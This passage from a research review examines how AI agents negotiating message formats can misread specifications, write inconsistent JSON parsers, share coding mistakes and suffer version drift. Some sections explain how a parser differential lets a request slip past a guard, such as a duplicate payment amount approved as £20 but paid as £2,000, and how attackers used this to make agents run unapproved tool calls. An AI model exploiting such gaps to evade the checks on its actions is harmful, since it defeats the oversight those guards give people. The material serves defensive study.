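Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, come closest to a direct test. They rewrote clear descriptions of programming tasks to make them ambiguous. One rewritten task is to write a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Another removes every number that appears twice and returns 1, 3, 5.

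Five models each wrote five programs per description. The researchers counted a pair of programs as conflicting if their results differed on at least one test.

| Programs compared | Clear text | Ambiguous text |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, harder tasks | 51.0% | 57.3% |
| All five models, easier tasks | 30.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4 with itself, easier tasks | 14.1% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with itself, easier tasks | 6.8% | 17.5% |

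Much of the 57% must come from ordinary bugs rather than from models misunderstanding each other. CodeLlama, the weakest of the five, solved only about 6% of the harder tasks on its first attempt. Most of the conflict was already there when the text was clear, and ambiguity added about six percentage points across models.

Ambiguity had a larger effect within a single capable model, and it more than doubled DeepSeek-V3's conflict rate. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models make fewer plain errors, so ambiguity may cause a larger share of their remaining conflicts, but checking this would require rerunning the test.

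Models also disagree when they only have to judge a text. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decide whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's written rules for its models. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.42, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules. Those rules include broad principles, such as being factual, which leave much more to judgment than a field for millimetres of rain does, so the result is more relevant to protocol documents that use terms like "urgent" or "high-risk" than to those that specify only measurements.

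Models can also interpret numeric limits inconsistently. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), researchers had a model translate each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times. The five translations disagreed for 12 requirements. One pair of requirements set flow-rate limits of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed at exactly 200. After the researchers used a logic solver's feedback to clarify the text, all the translations matched. In *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026), a single description of a business process similarly produced several valid process models that behaved differently in simulation.

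The one randomised test of whether a tidier layout helps found little benefit. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, had GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 turn short accounts of psychological theories into equations. Some accounts were connected prose, while others presented the same statements under labels such as "HOLD FIXED" and "INTERVENE". Panossian set 27 criteria in advance for concluding that labels brought the two models' programs closer together. No analysis met more than six of them, although one measure of distance moved in the expected direction. Psychological theories are very different from message formats, and both models came from OpenAI, but the result fits the weather protocol, which already has a neat layout and lacks only a few facts.

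A longer document doesn't reliably help either. *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026) compared specifications that coding agents wrote for one another to implement. Kiro's ran to about 1,597 lines and Gemini's to about 193, but the longer ones did not consistently lead to better code. When Gemini rewrote a Kiro specification in its own preferred form before using it, the results changed substantially. The same approach did not generally improve Copilot's results.

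Alice and Bob could each restate their agreement in the same way before coding. But each restatement would itself be a new interpretation.

### Whether models ask first

Details that a protocol document leaves open do less harm if a model asks about them before writing code, but without special help, models rarely ask the right questions. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 419 programming tasks with missing details and compared their questions with a reference list of those that needed answers. The models could ask up to five questions per task. GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the listed questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32%. The models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have reduced these figures.

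The paper's own method, CONTRA, raised the average across the four models from 19% to 38%, but they still missed most of the listed questions. CONTRA generates many candidate questions and two plausible answers to each, then writes three programs for each answer. It keeps a question only if the two groups of programs give consistently different results on some shared input. For the weather protocol, it would keep a question about whether to return the daily high or the mean, because one group of programs would return 15 and the other 11. It would probably discard a question about the order of the JSON fields.

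Agents seem particularly weak on the meaning of data. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measured how much of the information needed before coding appeared in agents' work on software issues. The agents covered the purpose and scope of a task best and were weaker on interfaces, code structure and the meaning of data. Codex covered 41.9% of the expected points about what the data meant. An agent that writes a routine from a protocol document depends heavily on knowing what the data means.

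Training can make models more willing to ask questions. An agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. This is an easier target than Fang and colleagues set, since any question counts, even one that misses the important detail. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a benchmark of 285 underspecified tasks on which models differed widely in how they sought clarification. If Bob asks nothing, Alice might therefore conclude that the document is clear when Bob's model simply seldom asks.

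Telling a model to look for ambiguity can lead it to flag clear text as ambiguous. When Yang and colleagues asked models whether a description was ambiguous, Claude 3.5 flagged at least 97% of the descriptions that contained a word with several meanings, but only about half of the descriptions it flagged were ambiguous. The comparison used equal numbers of clear and ambiguous texts, so a model that flagged everything would have done about as well.

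It is easiest to ask about unclear terms during the negotiation, because both models are already reading the text and neither has written any code. In the weather example, Alice's opening proposal named the fields without units, and Bob's model added degrees Celsius and millimetres without being asked, which settled two points that could have caused serious errors. But neither model asked which temperature of the day the other meant.

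## Bugs and disagreements in the parsers that models write

Even if Alice's and Bob's models read the weather protocol the same way, the code they write can fail. Suppose Alice's routine looks for a field called `weather_condition`, although the document clearly calls it `weatherCondition`. This is a bug in the routine. Then suppose one of Bob's replies gives the temperature twice, as 11 and then as 15. Alice's routine uses the last value, while the program that logs her forecasts uses the first. Both choices are reasonable because the protocol has no rule about repeated fields, but the two programs end up with different temperatures for the same forecast.

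A programmer can fix the misspelt field by correcting one routine. The disagreement is harder to find, because each program can pass its own tests. Fixing it means choosing a rule for both programs. It can also be hard to tell which of these faults has occurred. *CornerCase* (2026), a tool for testing protocol software, has a language model explain each disagreement and score from 0 to 10 how likely it is to be a real bug. Some disagreements come from a badly configured program or from a case where the specification arguably allows several behaviours.

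A parser differential is one message that two parsers of the same format interpret differently. If P₁(m) is what parser 1 returns for message m, either a set of values or a rejection, then m is a differential when

P₁(m) ≠ P₂(m)

If one parser accepts the message and the other rejects it, the rejection normally raises an error, but if both accept it and return different values, the failure is silent. An error can still do harm. In the 5G case where one program skips a stale session number and the other drops the phone's connection, Dang and colleagues warn that an attacker who can insert one bogus number could disconnect the phone.

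Two parsers can also agree and both be wrong. Babel, a protocol that routers use to find paths through a network, forbids router identifiers of all zeros or all ones. *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that FRRouting, an established routing program, accepted such identifiers without any visible symptom. Another Babel program lacked the same check, so comparing the two would not have exposed the bug.

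### Five JSON messages with more than one result

The weather protocol uses JSON. The current internet standard for JSON, RFC 8259 (Bray, 2017, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*), leaves several choices to whoever writes the parser, so parsers can disagree even though the format looks simple.

| Message | One result | Another result | Position of RFC 8259 |
|---|---|---|---|
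| `{"temperature": 11, "temperature": 15}` | 15 | 11, or an error | names "SHOULD be unique" |
| `{"bookingId": 9007199254740993}` | 9007199254740993 | 9007199254740992 | parsers may limit precision |
| `{"temperature": 11, "precipitation": null}` | no data | 0 mm | null is a legal value; its meaning is left open |
| `{"precipitation": "12"}` | the number 12 | the text "12", or an error | text and numbers are separate types; conversion is left open |
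| `{"temperature": 11} {"temperature": 15}` | 11 | an error | one value per text, but parsers may accept extensions |

RFC 8259 calls the behaviour of software that receives a JSON object with duplicate keys "unpredictable". Many parsers return only the last pair, others report an error, and some return every pair. Tim Bray, who edited the standard, wrote in the blog post *JSON Lesson* (2013) that he had only just learned that duplicates were legal. The definition on json.org didn't mention them, while the JavaScript standard said that a later value overwrites an earlier one. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015), published as RFC 7493, defines a stricter subset of JSON that forbids duplicate keys, including keys that become identical once a parser decodes their escaped characters.

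Parsers can disagree about large integers. Many programs store numbers in double precision, which has 53 significant binary digits and can represent every integer up to 2⁵³, or 9007199254740992. Just above that, it can represent only every second integer, so the usual rounding rule turns 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992. Python's standard parser keeps the integer exact, but JavaScript's rounds it. If a booking protocol used numbers this large, Alice's Python routine could ask about one booking and Bob's JavaScript routine could look up another. RFC 8259 guarantees exact agreement only for integers between −(2⁵³ − 1) and 2⁵³ − 1. RFC 7493 recommends sending integers outside that range as text.

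**Number sent as text.** That recommendation works only if the receiver knows that the text stands for a number. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, tested official software kits for the Model Context Protocol and found that one turned "12" into 12 and another rejected it. If a routine keeps the text, later arithmetic can go wrong. In JavaScript, adding 5 to "12" gives "125", so a total for two days of rain could come out as 125 mm instead of 17.

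When the database has no figure for `precipitation`, Bob might leave the field out or send it as null. Python's usual way of looking up a field raises an error if the field is missing but returns the empty value `None` if it is null. Go's standard decoder, filling an ordinary number field in a new record, leaves it at 0 in both cases. Alice would then tell her customers that no rain is coming, when Bob didn't know.

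The JSON grammar allows exactly one value per text, so a strict parser rejects two objects in a row. A decoder written for streams may return the first object and leave the rest for later. Parsers also disagree about messages that stop early. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut off a message in the middle of the number 12, strict parsers rejected it, but a parser for partial output in LangChain, a popular agent framework, closed the object and returned 1.

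Alice and Bob could settle most of these cases by adding a few rules to the protocol document, such as following RFC 7493 and requiring every listed field to contain a non-null value of the stated type. Their routines would still have to enforce those rules. Python's standard JSON parser silently keeps the last value of a duplicated key unless the programmer adds code to catch the duplicate, and a model writing a short routine may well use the default.

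### When one program checks a message and another acts on it

A differential between Alice and Bob usually gives one of them wrong data. It becomes a security problem when a check uses one parser and the action uses another. Suppose Alice also pays for bookings. A guard program approves payments up to £100, and a separate routine then makes them. If a request contains the amount twice, as 20 and as 2,000, the guard may read 20 and approve it while the routine pays 2,000. The guard's log would show an approved payment of £20, so an auditor would find nothing wrong.

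Web servers have had this problem for years. Many websites put a gateway in front of the server that produces the pages, to filter requests before forwarding them. The gateway often sends requests from several visitors over one connection, so both programs have to work out where each request ends. If they disagree, the server may read some bytes as a new request when the gateway treated them as the contents of the previous one, so the gateway never applied its rules to the new request. This is called HTTP request smuggling, and it can bypass access controls or send one visitor's page to another.

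*The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for such disagreements by sending the same streams of requests to many web servers and gateways. Each server returns the address, headers, body and HTTP version that it parsed. Each gateway forwards its version of the request to a simple program that sends back the exact bytes it received, which shows how the gateway changed the request. The system makes new requests by mutating earlier ones, and it chooses which to mutate next by measuring which code each server ran.

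Most disagreements between web servers are harmless, so Kallus and colleagues keep only those that the standard's options don't explain and that remain after the tidying programs normally apply to messages. For example, the standard allows servers either to reject a certain kind of request with no stated length or to accept it and treat its body as empty. Some servers accept it and many others reject it, so Kallus and colleagues discard that disagreement.

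Kallus and colleagues reported over 100 parsing bugs in popular web servers, and developers had fixed 68 by the time of the paper. They judged 39 of the bugs to be exploitable. They reported ten vulnerabilities in the Python server Aiohttp and none in Jetty or Deno. They also report that nearly all pairs of HTTP implementations disagree substantially. One reason is that the standards require senders to follow the grammar but mostly let receivers interpret malformed messages as they like.

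Some of the bugs become dangerous only in combination. For example, many servers accept a line ending in a part of the message where the standard forbids it. Kallus and colleagues know of no gateway that would make this exploitable, but someone could write one later. Negotiated formats make such combinations harder to control, because every new agreement can create a pair of parsers that no researcher has compared. However, request smuggling needs a chain of programs that read the same bytes. If Alice uses a single routine both to check a reply and to act on it, a difference between her parser and Bob's can't bypass the check.

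Agent software already has flaws of this kind. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one in the official Go kit for the Model Context Protocol. The kit ignored capitalization when matching field names, although the underlying standard requires exact names. A program inspecting messages in transit could therefore miss a field that the kit would act on. OSV's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.0, rated high, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-27896* listed no known exploitation in February 2026. The developers fixed the flaw by switching to another parser, which turned out to have a different flaw in how it matched names.

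Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz measured how common such differences are in software that handles agents' tool calls. They gave identical inputs to twelve parsers and five programs that validate messages against a schema, and most pairs disagreed on some inputs. Among 4,693 schemas from deployed tool servers, 558 (about 12%) produced different values or verdicts in different components. They also showed that an attacker can exploit these differences to get an agent to run a call that its guard never approved.

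This study is the closest available to a measurement of a negotiated format, but its inputs were deliberately awkward. As far as the researchers could observe, none of the ten language models put a duplicate key directly into a tool call. Two honest agents would probably encounter duplicate keys rarely, and missing fields and numbers sent as text more often.

### How often models write faulty parsers

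No one seems to have measured error rates for the routines that agents write after negotiating a format. The best substitute is *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents were asked to build 22 programs, many of them parsers, from published standards. The agents wrote in MoonBit, a new programming language with little existing code to copy. They could see 10% of the tests and submit repeatedly, learning each time whether they had passed the hidden ones. A program counted as solved only if it passed every hidden test, including tests with malformed input.

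| Model | Easy tasks solved | Medium tasks solved | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 of 6 | not run | not run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 6 | not run | not run |

The easy tasks, which include parsing CSV (a plain format for tables) and INI (a format for settings files), are the most relevant here. Even these are larger than the weather protocol. GPT-5.3-Codex needed 467 lines for its CSV parser, while Alice's routine can call an existing JSON library and read three fields. If a strong model can build a complete CSV parser, it should follow the clear rules in a short protocol document nearly every time. Models released since this test would probably do better on the harder formats.

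However, the agents had help that Alice's model may lack. Alice's model has one example in the document to work from and no hidden tests to reveal a failure. The CSV parser also took GPT-5.3-Codex about 13 minutes and cost roughly $1.85 in model calls, about 40 times what Alice and Bob spent on their whole setup. The cheaper models did much worse than the leading ones, and an owner who adopts a negotiated format to save money may also pick a cheap model to write the routine.

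Many failed programs were nearly correct. Claude Opus 4.6's parsers for the data formats YAML and TOML passed 344 of 345 tests and 718 of 733 tests, respectively. Kimi K2.5 passed an average of 92% of the tests per easy task but fully solved only two of the six tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the remaining faults to rarely used rules and unusual cases. A parser like this could run for months before a message exposed the error, and by then its owner would have little reason to suspect the parser.

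*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 programs, written by seven models, that had failed to compile or had crashed. The programs often omitted basic input validation, and even the largest models frequently made simple mistakes. Because the study collected only these failures, it gives no overall error rate and excludes programs that ran without crashing but gave wrong results.

Parsers that people write have bugs too. Zheng and colleagues found 69 bugs in existing parsers for nine network protocols, 36 of them confirmed. *Large Language Models for Validating Network Protocol Parsers* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) reports seven more in one program's parser for a protocol that detects broken network links, five of them previously unknown. Established programs have users who report faults, but Alice's routine may have only one user and one counterpart.

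### Checking the whole message first

Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and others developed language-theoretic security, an approach that treats the set of valid messages as a formal language. The parser must decide whether an input belongs to that language. They argue that designers should keep the format simple enough for a program to decide this for every input, and that the program should reject anything invalid before other code acts on it.

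Programs often mix checking with acting. Bob's routine might read the date and start a database query before it detects that the location is missing. In a larger task, it might reserve a hotel room before it reaches an invalid field. If a separate parser checks the whole message first, the rest of the routine only has to handle valid input.

Simple formats make it easier to verify that two parsers accept the same messages. This is difficult for HTTP because a sender can give the length of a request's contents in a header or send the contents in chunks, each with its own length, and there are numerous exceptions. The weather protocol's request has only two text fields, so Bob's parser could accept only requests with exactly one `date` in the form YYYY-MM-DD, exactly one `location`, and no other fields. Even then, the location could be almost any text, which matters if Bob's routine inserts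 it into a database query.

This approach contradicts Postel's principle, an old piece of internet advice that programs should be strict about what they send and tolerant of what they receive. Tolerance helped early programs work together despite small faults. Kallus and colleagues note that HTTP/1.1 dates from a time when the security consequences of this principle were not well known. An agent that hands a malformed message to its language model is even more tolerant.

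Strict rejection can also cause failures. If Bob adds a humidity field to the reply, a strict routine at Alice's end will stop working, although Alice doesn't need humidity. Many protocols have receivers ignore unknown fields so that one side can add information without breaking the other's parser. A protocol document should at least specify whether to reject or ignore unknown fields, since otherwise one model may write a strict routine and the other a tolerant one. Strictness also doesn't catch a wrong value in the right form, such as the Fahrenheit forecast.

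Some recent designs apply this approach to agents and access control. *PCM* (2026), a protocol in which agents attach evidence to their claims, makes the absence of parser differentials a design requirement. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) writes access rules as part of a message format and uses EverParse, a tool that generates parsers with mathematical proofs that cover every possible input, not just those tested.

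### Limits of shared parsers, schemas and generated checks

The simplest precaution is for both agents to use the same parsing library. They would then treat duplicate keys and large integers alike, provided they also used the same version and settings. But Alice may run Python and Bob JavaScript, so they may not be able to share a library. Using libraries from the same source isn't enough either, since Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that two official development kits for the Model Context Protocol accept different inputs. Even a shared library only parses the JSON, and the model still writes the code that picks out the temperature and decides whether to warn customers.

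A machine-readable schema can cover more of the format, for example by restricting "weatherCondition" to the four permitted words. But programs that apply schemas differ in which schema version they support and how they handle default values. Under the common JSON Schema standard, an object may contain undeclared fields unless the schema forbids them, so Alice may think the schema is stricter than it is.

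Models are often unreliable at writing the checks directly from the prose. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 291 tasks, each with a written requirement and a program that was supposed to meet it. The agents had to write checks that would accept every correct program and reject faulty ones. No agent succeeded on more than 63% of the tasks. The checks tended to copy details of the program the agent had seen, so they rejected other programs that the requirement allowed. When the researchers supplied a faulty program instead, the share of reliable checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points.

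These tasks came from real software projects and are harder than checking five weather fields, but the results still suggest that Alice's model shouldn't base its checks on Alice's routine. If that routine takes only whole numbers, the model might write a check that rejects 22.5 degrees, even though that value is in the protocol's example. If the routine uses Fahrenheit, the check might accept the wrong unit.

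The model can instead write a formal description of the format and let a conventional tool generate the parser. *3DGen* (2024) uses EverParse to do this for binary formats. The generated code parses exactly the format in the description and is free of memory errors. Earlier users of the underlying language needed 18 months to write about 5,000 lines of such descriptions, and *3DGen* aims to reduce that work. If Alice and Bob generated their parsers from one shared description, they would avoid most of the differentials in the table above. Someone would still have to check that the description matches what the two agents meant.

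The agents could also choose a format that allows fewer ways to encode the same data than JSON does. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) presents a verified parser for CBOR, a binary format that extends JSON's set of data types. Ordinary CBOR has the same problem with duplicate keys as JSON. Its deterministic form requires the shortest encoding for each integer and a fixed order for the keys, so the same data always has the same binary representation, which security-critical protocols need. But CBOR messages are harder to read than JSON, both for people and for a model that has to step in when a routine fails.

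For an agent with a separate guard, the best-tested precaution is to parse each message once. The guard keeps only the fields that the schema allows and passes their values to the routine, which never receives the original text. In tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, this stopped all 7,412 crafted inputs. Strict validation alone and comparing the results of two parsers both failed against an attacker who knew about the defense. Parsing once prevents Alice's guard and routine from interpreting a message differently, but Bob still has to parse Alice's next message with a different parser.

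## Do independently written routines make the same mistakes?

If Alice's and Bob's routines contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. Software engineers have long studied whether human programmers working separately make the same mistakes, and in 2026 several groups tested this on language models.

### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All versions run on every input, and a voter takes the majority's output as correct. Separately written programs can still fail on the same input, which is called common-mode failure. This is the method's main weakness because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the versions share.

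The argument for the method assumes that versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input makes another's failure no more likely. If each version fails on a fraction p of inputs, two independent versions both fail on p² of them. For p = 0.001, that is one input in a million.

Some engineers use just two versions of a program and treat agreement between them as a sign that both are right. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. Alice and Bob would be reasoning the same way if they took a successful exchange as evidence that their routines were correct.

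Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate: some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of programs that fail on input x. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is then

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the chance that two programs fail together if their failures are independent, and the variance is the extra risk that arises because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.25%, which is 100 times as often.

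Littlewood and Miller extended this to programs from two different development processes, which are like two agents running on different models. The extra term is then the covariance between the two processes' failure rates, which can be small or even negative if the processes tend to produce programs that fail on different inputs. A pair of agents running on the same model is closer to Eckhardt and Lee's case.

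### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a simplified anti-missile program from one specification. The program checks 15 mostly geometric conditions on a set of radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each student's version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more inputs and compared its output with a trusted program's.

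Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post, puts the number expected if the programs failed independently at 127.

To test whether chance could explain such an excess, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

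where K is the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed, n is the total number of inputs, and P is the probability of such an overlap under independence. A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at their chosen level, and they got 100.51.

One of the shared mistakes concerned three points on a straight line. The angle at any one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. Knight and Leveson attributed it to a poor grasp of geometry. They didn't blame the specification for the common faults, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

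Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

### The same task with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 models running in five coding tools. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 configurations. Forty-eight of these produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

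| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested on a million inputs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Shared failures expected under independence | about 127 | 115.36 |
| Shared failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| z | 100.51 | 29.20 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but their failures still overlapped far more than they would by chance. Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so these programs wrongly reported that the points didn't fit. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several coding tools.

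Ron and colleagues' analysis of the faults only partly supports their claim that most of the errors come from weaknesses in the specification. The circle mistake looks like bad geometry. The specification is ambiguous for two other conditions, because it leaves open whether to compare an angle directly or through its complement. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers with the limited-precision comparison that the task requires. Ron and colleagues class most of the remaining faults as programming errors.

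Using different coding tools reduced the overlap only modestly. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%). The overlap also persisted across programming languages, where 81 of 146 pairs (55%) matched exactly.

Voting still reduced failures: a single program failed on 387.44 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 130.99. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no observed failure. The drop in the average exaggerates the benefit, though, because one program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, probably because at least two of their members had made the circle mistake.

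### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single geometry task could be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Each model attempted each problem five times for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles, which produced up to 900 programs per problem. The researchers dropped those that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

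If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests independently, they should share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail two of ten tests should share 0.4 failures. Nogueira and colleagues subtracted this average from the observed number of shared failures and divided the difference by its standard deviation, so a score of 0 is consistent with independence. If both programs in the example fail the same two tests, they score 3.

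The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that rise occurs because the maximum score grows with the number of tests. Even so, about 66% of pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases overlapped significantly more than chance would predict.

In simulated majority votes, three programs from one model achieved 27% of the improvement expected if their errors were independent, and three from at least two models achieved 44%. With groups of five, the figures were 24% and 44%. Changing the language had a smaller effect, and changing the prompt had hardly any.

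The similarity of failures also depended on the models. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, with a score of 0.80, while some pairs of weaker models scored as high as 2.40. But no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS by itself. An owner would therefore gain more from choosing a strong model than from adding a weaker one for variety.

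Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as a grid's dimensions, when the answer depended on how values were arranged. Programs can disagree on individual tests and still share a misconception, so Alice and Bob may fix one visible disagreement without removing its cause.

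The contest problems were clearly worded and had one correct answer, so ambiguity can't explain much of the overlap. But the models were not the largest available, and the stronger ones had less in common with other models. Newer models may share fewer mistakes across vendors, though the study found that attempts by the same strong model remained closely correlated.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports overlapping failures among programs from 14 models on three older contest tasks. On one task, the models struggled with nearly all 99 tests, while most human-written programs in the comparison were fully correct. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models missed requirements such as the exact output format, though they didn't establish the cause. If they are right, the models shared a mistake about a format.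 They also found that pairing programs in different languages, such as C++ and Java, often reduced the overlap considerably. The launch-interceptor results support that finding only weakly.

### Missing rules in protocol code

The closest evidence on protocol software concerns a gap in a specification. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 14 models each wrote three resolvers, the programs that carry out DNS lookups. A resolver can guard against forged replies by randomly mixing capital and small letters in the name it asks about, then accepting only replies that repeat the same pattern. The specification omitted this check, and all 42 resolvers lacked it.

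Thirteen of the 14 models named the defence when Li and colleagues asked them beforehand which security checks a resolver needs, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why their programs lacked it. After the researchers added the requirement to the specification, the matching attack's success rate fell from 100% to 34%. All the models ran inside the same coding tool, Claude Code, which may have made their programs more alike.

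Even if Alice's and Bob's models come from different companies, both could likewise leave out a plausibility check on temperatures if the protocol document doesn't require one.

Other gaps force each model to choose, and the two can choose differently. *The Specification Gap* (2026) gave two coding agents opposing preferences about how to store data. When the specification named the list to use, both agents used it. When it said only "Publish positions", each followed its own preference and their code was incompatible. Because the preferences were assigned, the result doesn't show how often models diverge on their own. Dang and colleagues found similar conflicts between 5G programs written by separate human teams.

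When a message format leaves out a check, both models can easily omit it, so they may make the same error. Their errors may differ when the format leaves a choice open, because each model then has to pick something.

### What this means for Alice and Bob

The studies above compare programs that do the same job, whereas Alice's routine builds a message and Bob's reads it. The studies' results therefore apply mainly to the meaning of each field, which both models must get right.

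Suppose Alice's customers want the day's high, but both models take "temperature" to mean the daily average. On a day with an average of 11 and a high of 15, Bob sends 11 and Alice reports 11. Neither routine raises an error, but the customers get the wrong number. More test messages between the two routines won't reveal the mistake, because both use the daily average.

Suppose only Bob's model makes that mistake. The field still contains a valid number, so it causes no error. But Alice and Bob can find the difference by working through a sample day and comparing what each expects the field to contain. A difference in format, such as a date written as 27/09/2024, would probably raise an error on the first message.

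Some shared mistakes do no harm at first. If both routines misspell `weatherCondition` as `weather_condition`, Alice still gets the right forecast. But when a third agent reuses the protocol document and spells the field correctly, the first two routines reject its messages, and their owners may assume that the new agent is at fault.

A simple calculation shows why different models could make errors easier to find. Assume that a field has one correct reading and one wrong one, and that each model picks the wrong one 5% of the time. The chance that exactly one model is wrong is

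P(one wrong) = 0.05 + 0.05 − 2 × P(both wrong)

| Overlap between the models' errors | Both wrong | Only one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| Moderate | 2% | 6% |
| Strong | 4% | 2% |

These rates are illustrative. With strong overlap, the agents disagree least often, but they share two-thirds of their errors, which a comparison therefore can't detect. With no overlap, they disagree almost five times as often, and nearly every error produces a difference that a test could detect.

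Two agents on one model are probably closer to the bottom row, and two agents on strong models from different vendors closer to the top. This is an inference, mostly from the contest results, because no study seems to have compared such pairs on a negotiated format. Those results may overstate how many errors stay hidden. Nogueira and colleagues counted two programs as failing together if both got the same test wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. If Alice and Bob got different wrong answers, their disagreement would still reveal an error.

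Alice can't choose Bob's model, but she can have a model from another vendor write a second version of her own routine and compare the two on sample messages. That should expose some mistakes before she relies on the format. A human-written version may be a better comparison, because Almeida and colleagues found that pairing a human-written program with a model-written one usually reduced shared failures more than pairing two model-written programs. For the weather protocol, Alice could check a few of Bob's figures against an established forecast service, which would reveal that 11 was not the day's high.

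## What changes after the agreement: version drift

Even if Alice and Bob read the weather protocol the same way and both wrote correct routines, their exchange can still go wrong a month later. Version drift is a change on one side, after agreement, that alters what messages mean or whether the other side accepts them. No one seems to have tracked a negotiated format over time to measure how often this happens. The best evidence comes from language models calling software tools, and it applies to protocol documents only by analogy.

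### What the hash leaves open

Unless someone deliberately engineers a collision, Agora's hash guarantees that both agents hold the same text, but anything outside the text can change without changing the hash.

| What changes | Example | What Alice sees |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's routine | Bob's model rewrites it, and it now cuts 11.6 down to 11 | slightly lower numbers |
| The database behind the routine | Bob's supplier switches from the daily mean to the daily high | higher numbers |
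| Bob's model | Bob answers rare requests with a model, and the provider updates it | a different reading of an open point |
| An outside text that the document mentions | a list of place names gains a second London | perhaps a forecast for the wrong city |
| Bob's list of supported protocols | Bob drops the weather protocol | "rejected", with no reason |

Only the last of these is sure to raise an error. Marro and colleagues dealt with part of the fourth by having Agora documents refer to other protocol documents by hash, which fixes their text too. But a document can also refer to a web page, which its owner can edit at any time, or to the latest edition of a standard.

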